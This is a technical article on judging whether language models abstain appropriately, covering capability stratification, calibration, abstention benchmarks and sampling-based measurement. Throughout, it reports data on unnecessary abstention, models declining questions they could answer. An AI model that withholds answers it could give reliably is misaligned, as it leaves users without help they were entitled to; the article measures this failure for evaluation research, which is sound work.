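# Judging whether a language model abstains appropriately, given what it can answer

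## What appropriate abstention means, and why it depends on the model

A language model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Evaluators study abstention because a model that always answers will sometimes make things up, while one that abstains too readily is of little use. Whether an abstention is appropriate depends on what the model can answer, so an evaluator can't judge it from the question and reply alone. Suppose an evaluator asks two models in what year the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed, and both reply "I don't know". The evaluator then makes each model answer ten times. The first gives the correct year, 1879, every time, while the second gives seven different years and 1879 only once. The first model should have answered because it could do so reliably, but the second was right to abstain.

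Whether a model behaved well on a question therefore depends on whether it can answer and on whether it does, which makes four outcomes.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can answer the question** | Appropriate answer | Unnecessary abstention (error) |
| **The model cannot answer the question** | Missed abstention (error) | Appropriate abstention |

An unnecessary abstention deprives the user of an answer the model could have given, while a missed abstention usually gives them a false one. Replying "1881" would have been a missed abstention for the second model, and so would replying "1879", because a model that is right one time in ten is guessing even when its answer is correct. A model that can answer a question may still sometimes get it wrong, but that is an ordinary error that better abstention would not have prevented.

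Filling in the table requires capability stratification, which means sorting the benchmark questions by whether, or how often, the model under test can answer them. The questions it can answer form its within-ability group, and the rest form its beyond-ability group. A model's expected accuracy on a question is its probability of answering correctly, which an evaluator estimates from the share of correct answers among repeated samples. A model that is right six times in ten should probably answer a pub quiz question but abstain on a question about a drug dose. The line between the groups therefore depends on the answer threshold, p*, which is the probability of being right above which answering is worth more than abstaining, given the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one.

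### Abstention, refusal and confidence

The research literature uses "abstention" more loosely than this. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts any refusal to answer as abstention and groups the reasons by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Refusals based on human values are better treated separately as safety refusals, where the model declines because a policy forbids the answer, whatever the model knows. A model that won't explain how to make a nerve agent is making a safety refusal, whereas it abstains if it declines to date the Tay Bridge disaster because it doesn't know the date. It may say "I can't help with that" in both cases, so an evaluator who counts them together will mistake a cautious policy for a lack of knowledge.

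Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, so a model that answers 80 out of 100 questions has 80% coverage. Coverage doesn't depend on which questions the model skips, so one model could skip the 20 hardest and another the 20 easiest, and both would have 80% coverage.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Discrimination is how well a signal, such as confidence or abstention itself, separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. A model with 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but its 80% confidence is badly calibrated because none of those answers are correct.

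A model can have either property without the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formal definitions. Let C be the confidence and let Z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Perfect calibration means that Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, and the expected calibration error is the average of |Pr(Z = 1 | C) − C|. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to hold back. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the opposite case, a model that ranks its one correct answer above its one incorrect answer but is far too confident overall.

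In practice, abstention suffers mostly from poor discrimination, meaning that the model's confidence doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer carries more confidence than a random incorrect one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, close to the average of the published values it reviewed. Using that signal to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the valid answers. So a developer can report excellent calibration for a model that must still withhold about half of its correct answers to be safe to rely on.

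### Two ways for a question to be unanswerable

Environment-level unanswerability means that no model could answer a question in the given setting, because information or a tool is missing or because the question itself is faulty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) takes an example from work on tool use, in which a model with no clock or web access is asked for the current time in Park Forest Village. No completion is correct in that setting. Because this kind of unanswerability depends on the setting as well as the question, giving the model a clock would make the question answerable.

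The other kind is model-level unanswerability, where the question has a correct answer but this model cannot give it, as with the second model and the Tay Bridge. Better training or a different model might solve the problem.

Faulty questions are easy to overlook in the first category. Gema and colleagues (2025), cited by Ravikumar, re-examined MMLU, a large and widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found errors in 6.49% of the questions on average and in 57% of those on virology. A model that knows the subject may still fail to match the answer key on a mislabelled question. An evaluator who trusts the key will class that question as beyond the model's ability, and will then praise an abstention or blame an answer without good reason.

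*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, makes nearly the same distinction, separating knowledge that a specific model lacks from knowledge that no human has. Its second category is narrower than environment-level unanswerability, which also includes questions that many people can answer, such as what time it is in Park Forest Village.

### What labels fixed in advance can judge

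Most abstention benchmarks label each question before any model sees it. The broadest, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), combines 20 datasets and gives each item a yes-or-no label for whether a model should abstain. The items that call for abstention fall into six scenarios: the answer is unknown to anyone, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the items by taking maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. A model might then see "How many eggs does she have left?" without being told who she is or how many she started with. They left out a set of safety prompts because their subject was uncertainty.

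A second language model then judged whether each reply was an abstention. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had also labelled. It used a broad definition of abstention, which can include answers with sufficient caveats. Its instructions also included the benchmark's label for the question, which may have biased some verdicts towards that label.

A fixed label is right for questions of this sort. Nobody can count the eggs, so every model should abstain, and the share of such questions on which a model abstains (its abstention recall) is a fair way to compare models. The best-known result from AbstentionBench is a comparison of this kind. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models given reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary instruction-tuned models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3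 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science, where their accuracy had improved. Their reasoning often included doubts about the question but still ended in a definite answer.

Two pairs of models from early 2025 are weak evidence for a general claim, but later studies found similar results. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six model families on 1,000 questions. Half came from AbstentionBench and half were school maths problems, some with one quantity removed. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. Overall, the instruction-tuned counterparts were better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven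 by four of the six pairs. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that raising GPT 5.4's reasoning level lowered its abstention rate on a very different task, which involved instructions to a robot about a pictured scene.

All of this evidence concerns questions that no model should answer. Such benchmarks also include questions labelled answerable, which is a problem because the label assumes that every model should answer them. AbstentionBench includes unaltered problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many models cannot solve them. If a weak model abstains because it cannot solve one, the benchmark counts the abstention as unwarranted.

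In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a full reward for a correct answer, a partial reward for "I don't know" and nothing for an error. Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, the most cautious setting cut the error rate on AIME, a competition maths exam, from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. The model rewarded only for correct answers got at most 20.9% of the problems right, so the cautious one lost at least one in seven correct answers but avoided nearly nine in ten errors. The researchers note that AbstentionBench's two classes don't cover problems that are answerable but beyond the model's ability, such as very hard maths problems, and that their model abstains on those too. They kept the benchmark's scoring unchanged, so the model's score fell for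 behaviour they had deliberately trained.

The standard formulas have the same flaw. Wen and colleagues collect them in a table that crosses the fixed label with the model's response. One of them, the over-conservativeness score, is the share of questions labelled answerable on which the model abstains. Suppose two models each abstain on 40 of 100 such questions, but the first could have answered all 40 and the second only 10. The first made 40 unnecessary abstentions and the second made 10, yet both score 40%. Their formula for abstention recall conflicts with this score, because it counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a case where the model should have abstained. A model that would get such a question wrong is therefore marked down on recall if it answers and for over-caution if it abstains.

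Some benchmarks try to get round this by choosing facts that the models cannot have. Wen and colleagues list test sets built on scientific papers or elections from 2023, later than the training data of the models then under test. These labels go out of date, since a model trained two years later may well have read about those elections. AbstentionBench has a similar problem on a smaller scale in its questions on current affairs. It labels a question "should abstain" if the answer changed between the October 2024 and December 2024 editions of the source dataset, and it applies one cutoff, the latest among the models tested, to all of them. If an answer changed in the spring of 2024, the question stays "answerable" even for a model whose training data stopped in 2023. Whether a model should know a given fact depends on what was in its training data and what it retained, and no label written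 beforehand can record this for models in general.

### Ravikumar's proposal

Ravikumar criticizes four benchmarks that shape the public rankings of models (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) for giving no credit when a model declines to answer. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average and abstaining scores zero, so a developer who wants a high ranking has an incentive to train the model to guess.

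He proposes four changes that are meant to work together. Benchmarks should score correct, wrong and abstained as three separate outcomes, with abstention worth more than an attempt wherever the model is unlikely to be right. Papers should report abstention rates beside accuracy, broken down by type of problem, because two models with 85% accuracy behave differently if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. Benchmarks should stratify by capability, so that readers can see whether a model abstains on the questions it is unlikely to get right. They should also report calibration, through the expected calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. He compares a model that is right 70% of the time and always 95% confident with one that is right half the time and always 50% confident. Only the second would be safe where errors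 have serious consequences. He also cautions that a model that answers only when it is sure will look well calibrated for that reason alone, so calibration scores over answered questions are strictly comparable only between models with the same coverage.

He thinks questions can already be stratified by environment-level unanswerability, because the truth about the question is the same for everyone, but he calls stratifying by model-level unanswerability an open problem for benchmark design. Using the model's own confidence to decide which questions it can answer does not solve the problem, because that confidence may be wrong and its reliability is part of what the test is meant to measure. As a stopgap, he suggests grouping questions by difficulty or subject.

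The proposal is a position paper by a single author and contains no new experiment. Its only numerical result comes from re-scoring published figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It relies on three earlier findings about rather different failures: models that invoke tools they do not have, models that mangle a text when told to remove sensitive passages, and a theorem about idealised systems that reason consistently. Ravikumar concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to present models, and he does not claim that his four changes are sufficient or that all four are needed. Developers have already improved abstention through training with the old benchmarks still in place, which is a difficulty for his argument. He replies that such training may not reach the questions that a model wrongly treats as ones it can answer, but he offers this as a conjecture. He suggests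 testing it with environment-level questions, which he admits are a stand-in, because the conjecture is about model-level questions and nobody has an agreed way to mark those. The scoring reforms seem sensible on their own merits, but the proposal does not solve the problem of marking model-level questions, and a verdict on the Tay Bridge example depends on solving it.

The problem is smaller for an evaluator with one model to test than for someone designing a public benchmark. A designer has to write labels that will hold for models that do not yet exist. The evaluator can put the questions to the model in hand and let the results supply the labels, much as Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, do when they treat a question as beyond a model if the model fails to solve it. The work then runs in this order:

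1. Set aside the questions that no model could answer in the test setting, and correct or drop the faulty ones.
2. Estimate, for each remaining question, how often this model is right when it gives an answer.
3. Choose the answer threshold from the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of silence, and use it to sort the questions into the within-ability and beyond-ability groups.
4. Let the model abstain freely, then count unnecessary abstentions in the within-ability group and missed abstentions in the beyond-ability group.
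5. Sort the questions again with other reasonable measurements and thresholds, and see whether the verdict changes.

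## Measuring what a model can answer by asking it many times

The simplest way to find out whether a model can answer a question is to ask it many times and count the right answers. One reply is weak evidence, because a language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared single replies with the model's accuracy over many replies. That accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 both where the single reply was right and where it was wrong.

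Strictly, expected accuracy is the share of correct replies over infinitely many draws, so any finite number of draws gives only an estimate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the grader and the temperature, which is the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words.
2. Put the question to the model k times, each time in a fresh conversation, with a prompt that asks for its best answer.
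3. Grade each reply and divide the number of correct ones by k.
4. Put the question in the within-ability group if the result reaches a chosen cut-off, and in the beyond-ability group if it doesn't.

The estimate holds only for the settings used to sample the answers. Published studies have used temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, and a higher temperature generally makes unlikely answers more frequent, whether right or wrong. The safest choice is the temperature the evaluator will later use to test abstention, so that both measurements concern the same behaviour. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next word. Repeating the question then yields the same answer, so the evaluator has to vary the prompt instead.

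### Samples that abstain

The prompt for this measurement shouldn't offer abstention as an option. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) warns that naming the abstention reply in an instruction can by itself raise abstention, which would lower the count of right answers for reasons unrelated to ability. The model will still abstain in some samples, and how the evaluator counts them can determine which group the question is placed in.

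Suppose that 20 draws produce nine right answers, one wrong answer and ten replies of "I don't know". The model's estimated accuracy is 45% if the evaluator counts the abstentions as wrong and 90% if the evaluator drops them. Counting them as wrong makes the test circular, because a model that abstains a lot will appear to know little, and its unnecessary abstentions will then be judged appropriate. Dropping them assumes that the model would have been right as often on the draws where it abstained as on those where it answered. That is probably too generous if the model tends to abstain when it would have answered wrongly.

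It is better to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, mostly with 20 runs per question, and records null responses as a separate outcome. The evaluator can then work out the lowest and highest possible expected accuracy. In the example, it is 45% if all ten abstentions would have been wrong answers and 95% if all would have been right. With a cut-off of 30%, the question belongs in the within-ability group either way. If the cut-off is 50%, the grouping depends on how the model would have answered when it abstained, so the evaluator should either keep sampling until there are enough real answers or make the model answer in a second pass.

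### Known and unknown questions in TriviaQA

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used an early and influential version of this procedure in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They wanted to train a model to abstain on what it didn't know, so they had to label every training question as known or unknown. They used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers, and sampled ten replies to each question from Meta's small chat model Llama-2-7b-chat at temperature 1.0. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on this dataset. They labeled a question as known only if all ten replies were correct. Abstentions caused little trouble, since a search for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure" found them in very few replies.

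By this rule, 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to respond to known questions with one of its own correct answers and to unknown questions with a fixed "I don't know" reply. Their main score is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or abstains on when it should. The last row of the table is calculated from their labels.

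| Method | Correct answers (% of all questions) | Abstentions on unknown questions (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites abstention | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 |
| Fine-tuning on the labels | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 |
| Best of ten replies | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0 | 54.95 | 54.95 |

In the main result, the tuned model handled 78.96% of test questions correctly. This variant generated ten replies to each question, and a second trained model chose among them. DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, came within about one percentage point of that result with a single reply per question.

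The totals do not show which kinds of errors each model made. The fine-tuned model abstained on 84% of the unknown questions, but also on 43% of the known ones. The prompted model abstained too rarely, on only 54% of its unknown questions. Yet it abstained on 91.67% of a set of questions about invented entities, which no model could answer. An evaluator who tested it only on those questions would have greatly overestimated its ability to abstain.

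The score also treats two cases differently from the four outcomes used to judge abstention here. It counts a correct answer to an unknown question as a success rather than a missed abstention, and a wrong answer to a known question as a failure of self-knowledge rather than an ordinary error. This matters because the all-correct rule labels a question "unknown" even if the model gets it right nine times in ten. Cheng and colleagues also sorted the questions at temperature 1.0 but tested every method except best-of-ten with greedy decoding, so some questions that the model missed once or twice in ten may be ones it would always get right with greedy decoding.

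They repeated the fine-tuning with cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. A lower cut-off puts more questions in the known group, and models trained on those labels answered more questions and gave more correct answers. With a higher cut-off, models abstained more and had a higher total, and the researchers conclude that raising the cut-off makes the model more truthful. Part of that gain may come from the scoring. If the replies stay the same and only the cut-off rises, correct answers still earn credit and more abstentions earn it too, so the total can't fall. A higher total is therefore a poor reason to prefer the strictest cut-off.

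The last comparison by Cheng and colleagues bears on whether the groups depend on the model or only on the questions. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from the replies of two other models of similar size. The total fell from 74.75% to 69.0% with labels from Mistral-7B-Instruct and to 61.9% with labels from Baichuan2-7B-chat. With the Baichuan labels, the model abstained on about four in five of the questions it knew. But those labels marked more questions as unknown, so the model may simply have learned to abstain more often. A cleaner test would have kept the share of unknown questions the same. The label counts are more direct evidence that the groups depend on the model, because the same rule applied to the same questions gave different proportions of known questions for different models, and larger Llama 2 models knew more of them.

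### What a cut-off counts as ability

The all-correct rule is an even stricter test of knowledge than it sounds. If a question has expected accuracy p and the draws are independent, the chance that at least m of k replies are correct is the binomial sum of C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k−j) for j from m to k. For ten out of ten, this reduces to p^10, so a question the model gets right 90% of the time passes only 35% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing under four rules.

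| Expected accuracy | 10 of 10 correct | At least 5 of 10 | At least 1 of 10 | At least 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.10 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.40 | under 0.1% | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

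Under the all-correct rule, a model "can answer" a question only if it almost never gets it wrong. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which applies the same reasoning to repeated multiple-choice tests, calculates that a model needs a success rate above 0.9999 to be sure of ten correct answers out of ten, and calls this requirement excessive. The rule gives a fairly clean within-ability group, but its beyond-ability group will contain many questions that the model nearly always gets right, and the evaluator will count abstaining on them as appropriate. This may be acceptable for questions about drug doses, where errors are dangerous, but it makes little sense for trivia.

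With a cut-off of five correct answers in ten, "can answer" means "is right at least half the time". Sampling error misclassifies some questions in both directions. A question with expected accuracy 0.4 passes 37% of the time, and one with 0.6 fails 17% of the time. More samples reduce these errors, so with 100 draws and a cut-off of 50, the question at 0.4 passes only about 3% of the time.

More samples don't help in the same way if the evaluator requires only one correct answer. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) describes the usual measure, pass@k, as the chance of at least one success in k attempts. As k grows, questions that the model almost always gets wrong begin to pass. A question with expected accuracy 0.02 passes 18% of the time with ten samples and 87% with 100, although the model's accuracy on it hasn't changed. Under the all-correct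 rule, more samples make passing harder, so a question with expected accuracy 0.99 passes 90% of the time with ten samples and 37% with 100. A cut-off set as a share of the samples, such as half, means the same thing for any number of samples.

Requiring only one success makes sense if someone can check the attempts and keep the right one, as with code that can be tested. It can also help to find traces of knowledge, though even 1,000 samples may not produce an answer the model holds. A user who asks a factual question usually gets one reply and can't check it, so for that user, a model that is right one time in fifty can't answer the question. The rule is nearly useless on four-option multiple-choice questions, because random guessing produces at least one right answer in ten attempts 94% of the time.

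Some systems draw several replies and give the user the most frequent one. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* explains that whether this vote is right depends on how the wrong answers split as well as on expected accuracy. If the correct answer is 1879, the vote will usually be right when the model gives that year 30% of the time and scatters its other replies over a dozen years, but usually wrong when it answers "1879" 40% of the time and "1881" 60% of the time. An evaluator testing such a system should treat each whole vote as one reply and run the vote repeatedly.

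### Finer categories and coarser ones

A single cut-off treats a question that the model gets right 45% of the time like one it never gets right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, instead sorted questions into four categories, a scheme they call SliCK. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short questions about people, places and works, built from the Wikidata database. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so they showed it four solved examples before each question. Because the choice of examples affected the answers, they used ten different sets, and for each set they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5.

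- HighlyKnown (24% of questions): the greedy answer was right with all ten sets of examples.
- MaybeKnown (23%): the greedy answer was right with some sets but not all.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): the greedy answer was never right, but at least one sampled answer was.
- Unknown (36%): no answer of either kind was right.

The choice of rule matters most for WeaklyKnown questions. They count as beyond the model's ability if an evaluator looks only at greedy answers, but within it if one correct answer among all 170 is enough. An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues gives some support to judging by greedy answers. They fine-tuned the model on other questions with the natural mix of categories and stopped when its performance peaked. It then answered 98.0% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 67.6% of MaybeKnown, 14.1% of WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of Unknown. Accuracy fell in the expected order, with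 WeaklyKnown much closer to Unknown than to MaybeKnown.

They also compared SliCK with self-assessment, in which the model estimates how likely the correct answer is to be true. When both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of those marked by self-assessment, so self-assessment had mislabeled more questions that the model could answer. SliCK's Unknown label was also less accurate with fewer than ten sets of examples. The researchers call the comparison with self-assessment preliminary, and all of these results come from one model.

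Later work has kept the scheme with small changes. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reduces it to three groups, for questions the model always, sometimes or never answers correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses 20 prompts and reports 46.6% HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown, 5.3% WeaklyKnown and 15.8% Unknown.

The categories go out of date when training changes what the model can answer. After Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only Unknown questions for 50 passes through the data, it answered 55.8% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when they stopped training early. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown facts by about 13 percentage points, to roughly 80%. Anyone who tunes a model to abstain should measure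 its ability again afterwards. Cheng and colleagues judged their tuned models by what the original model could answer, so some of the abstentions they counted as errors may have been on questions the tuned model could no longer answer.

Grading errors are a separate problem that more samples won't fix. Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, then read 100 replies that had failed. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference. If a model always gives the same valid paraphrase, it will fail every time, and the evaluator will record a fact the model knows as Unknown. A grader that is too lenient does the most damage when a question passes on a single success. If the grader accepts one wrong reply in a hundred at random, a question that the model never gets right still has a 63% chance of passing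 in 100 draws.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used a coarse measure, asking the model each training question once. It put the question in a "certain" set if the answer matched the label and in an "uncertain" set otherwise, then trained the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" accordingly. With one draw, a question's chance of entering the certain set equals the model's expected accuracy on it, so questions that the model gets right half the time are split at random, and a model guessing blindly would be "certain" about roughly a quarter of four-option questions. The training still worked reasonably well. On MMLU questions in subjects covered by the training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.87 after R-Tuning on a measure of how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, against 51.93 after ordinary fine-tuning. Noise in single labels can average out over thousands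 of training questions, but not when an evaluator has to judge one abstention.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no answer key. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 0.7, computed the entropy of the answers (which is zero if all ten agree and rises as they vary more), and labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy uncertain. Models trained this way did about as well as those trained using the answer key, and often better. But the method is flawed as a measure of ability, because it labels half the questions uncertain however much the model knows, and it counts a model as certain if it repeats the same mistake ten times.

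### Expected accuracy without a cut-off

Recent studies tend to keep the estimate as a number and use it as the target for a model's confidence. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) define the ideal confidence on a question as the model's expected accuracy on it. They estimated this from 20 samples at temperature 1, added one greedy answer, and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, grade all 21. They did this for three open models on more than 560,000 training questions from five datasets and about 70,000 test questions.

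Collecting correct answers for so many questions is expensive, so to need fewer, they trained the model in two steps. They first trained it to predict how often its sampled answers would agree with its greedy answer, which requires no answer key. They then corrected this prediction using the model's expected accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. With 1,000 such questions, the confidence of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an average AUROC of 84.4 out of 100, compared with 86.5 with the full set. Training on the 1,000 questions alone, following *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), reached 73.4.

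Agreement among samples can't replace correctness. In the same results, agreement had an AUROC of 90.2 on TriviaQA but only 55.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. Grouping those questions by agreement would have been little better than chance, whereas the model that had also learned from 1,000 graded questions reached 82.1.

Yang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using expected accuracy as the target instead of the correctness of one reply. Suppose a model's expected accuracy on a question is 0.6 and it reports exactly 60% confidence. Its squared error is zero against expected accuracy, but against single replies it is 0.16 when the reply is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. They prove that scoring against single replies always increases the average squared error by the variance of correctness. For one question with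 expected accuracy p, that variance is p(1 − p), which here is 0.6 × 0.4.

Keeping accuracy as a number lets the evaluator see how abstention changes with ability before choosing a cut-off. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses GPT-4o's mean accuracy over 20 runs at temperature 0.8 as a difficulty score for each question, and uses that score alongside the model's confidence to explain when it abstains. Judging a particular abstention still requires a cut-off, which the answer threshold supplies.

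### The cost in samples

The standard error of an accuracy estimated from k samples is the square root of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the expected accuracy. It is largest when p is 0.5, where the 95% margin is about plus or minus 31 percentage points with ten samples, 22 with 20, and 10 with 100. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 384 samples. Even ten right answers out of ten are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with an expected accuracy as low as 74%.

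These figures assume independent draws from one fixed prompt. The 170 answers per question in SliCK came from ten sets of examples, and answers that share a set tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than 170 independent draws would. They do cover variation in the prompt, which repeating one prompt can't. Covering that variation took more than 15 million answers for a single model, while Cheng and colleagues needed about one million for theirs.

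Twenty draws per question for 1,000 questions come to 20,000 short replies, but an evaluator doesn't need the same number of draws for every question. With a cut-off of one half, the evaluator can stop sampling a question that gets no right answers in ten, because a question with expected accuracy of 0.5 or more would do that badly at most once in a thousand times. The same reasoning applies to ten right answers out of ten. Extra draws should go to the questions with four, five or six right answers, where a few more replies may change the group. Both the number of draws saved and the possible error in the final score from misgrouping depend on how many questions lie in the middle. A strict cut-off such as 0.95 requires more draws, because ten right answers out of ten are no longer enough to show that a question is above the cut-off, so every question that looks well known needs further sampling.

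## Measuring what a model can answer by removing the option to abstain

Repeated sampling is expensive because it treats every question alike, including the many that the model answers without hesitation. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether the abstentions were necessary can go back to the declined questions and make the model answer them. The procedure takes two passes:

1. Put every question to the model once, with a prompt that lets it abstain, and grade the answers.
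2. Put the declined questions to it again, each in a fresh conversation. Keep the prompt and settings the same, but take out the option to abstain and ask for a best answer.
3. Grade these forced answers, and list separately any questions on which the model still abstains.
4. Put a question in the within-ability group if the answer finally obtained is right, and in the beyond-ability group if it is wrong.

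An abstention was unnecessary if the model's forced answer is right and appropriate if that answer is wrong. In the Tay Bridge example, the first model would reply "1879" when forced to answer, and the second model would probably name another year.

The method takes little computation because it collects only one answer per question, but one answer can misclassify a question. A declined question that the model would get right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being put in the beyond-ability group. Every wrong answer in the first pass also counts as a missed abstention, even if the model usually gets that question right. These errors matter less for totals. The share of forced answers that are right is a fair estimate of the model's average expected accuracy on the questions it declined, and with 400 such questions the 95% margin is at most about five percentage points. To judge particular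 abstentions, the evaluator can repeat the second pass, which still takes fewer answers than sampling every question repeatedly. The table assumes 1,000 questions, of which the model declines 400.

| Method | Replies | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, one reply per question in each | 1,400 | The total of unnecessary abstentions |
| Two passes, with 20 forced replies per declined question | 9,000 | Each abstention |
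| One free pass, plus 20 forced replies for every question | 21,000 | Each abstention and each answer |

### Free and forced reporting in memory research

Psychologists had the same problem when testing people's memory. A witness who says "I don't remember" may have forgotten, or may remember but not want to risk a mistake. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) classified memory tests partly by whether people may skip questions (free report) or must answer them all (forced report). Their 1996 paper, *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, used both kinds of report in one experiment.

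In their theory, a person retrieves the best answer they can find, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability exceeds a level set by the rewards and penalties. A test that lets people skip questions measures all three steps together, while one that requires an answer to every question measures only what they can retrieve.

In the experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could leave questions blank. Some gained a shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while others lost ten for each wrong answer. Students who had to write their own answers got 46.7% of the questions right when they had to answer everything. When they could leave blanks, they got about 38% right under either penalty, so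 they withheld right answers to eight or nine questions in every hundred. But the answers they did give were more accurate, with 76.4% right under the small penalty and 88.1% under the large one.

Other students took the same test with five options per question. They got 63.5% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip, they got 47.3% right with the small penalty and 43.6% with the large one. The gap is about twice as wide, but some of the extra right answers must have been lucky guesses. Forcing answers overstates how much people and models withhold whenever a guess has a fair chance of being right.

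Koriat and Goldsmith put the forced test first, the reverse of the order given above. Order matters with people because they remember their earlier answers. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of the other pass, so the evaluator can run the passes in either order. *No Special K!* (2007) followed the order given here, letting people skip questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and then collecting their best guesses on the ones they had skipped. In recent work on language models, the Refusal Index and I-CALM also use a second pass.

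### What happens without a second pass

Ren and colleagues' benchmark, UA-Bench, is scored without a separate pass that removes the option to abstain. It contains over 3,500 questions from six datasets, and they tested 18 models on it. A model may answer, reply "data uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or lacks information, or reply "model uncertain" if the question has an answer that the model can't reach. A question counts as beyond a model if it has an answer and the model fails to give it, rather than being marked "model uncertain" in advance.

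The problem is that, as Ren and colleagues describe the scoring, a model fails any answerable question on which it abstains, but also gets credit for recognising its limits if it replied "model uncertain". Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 answerable questions. If it answers those 60 and replies "model uncertain" to the rest, it has 40 failures and has flagged them all. If it answers only ten of them and replies "model uncertain" to the other 90 questions, it has 90 failures and has flagged all of those too. Its recall is 100% in both cases, although in the second it has abstained unnecessarily 50 times.

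The full score doesn't correct this. Let M be the number of failures and t the number of those the model flagged as "model uncertain". Let N be the number of questions with no answer and f the number of those it wrongly flagged the same way. Recall is t/M, precision is (t/M) / (t/M + f/N), and the score is their harmonic mean (F1). Precision drops only when the model says "model uncertain" about a question with no answer. Ren and colleagues also report accuracy, which would fall from 60% to 10% in the example, but accuracy is low both when a model can't answer and when it merely doesn't.

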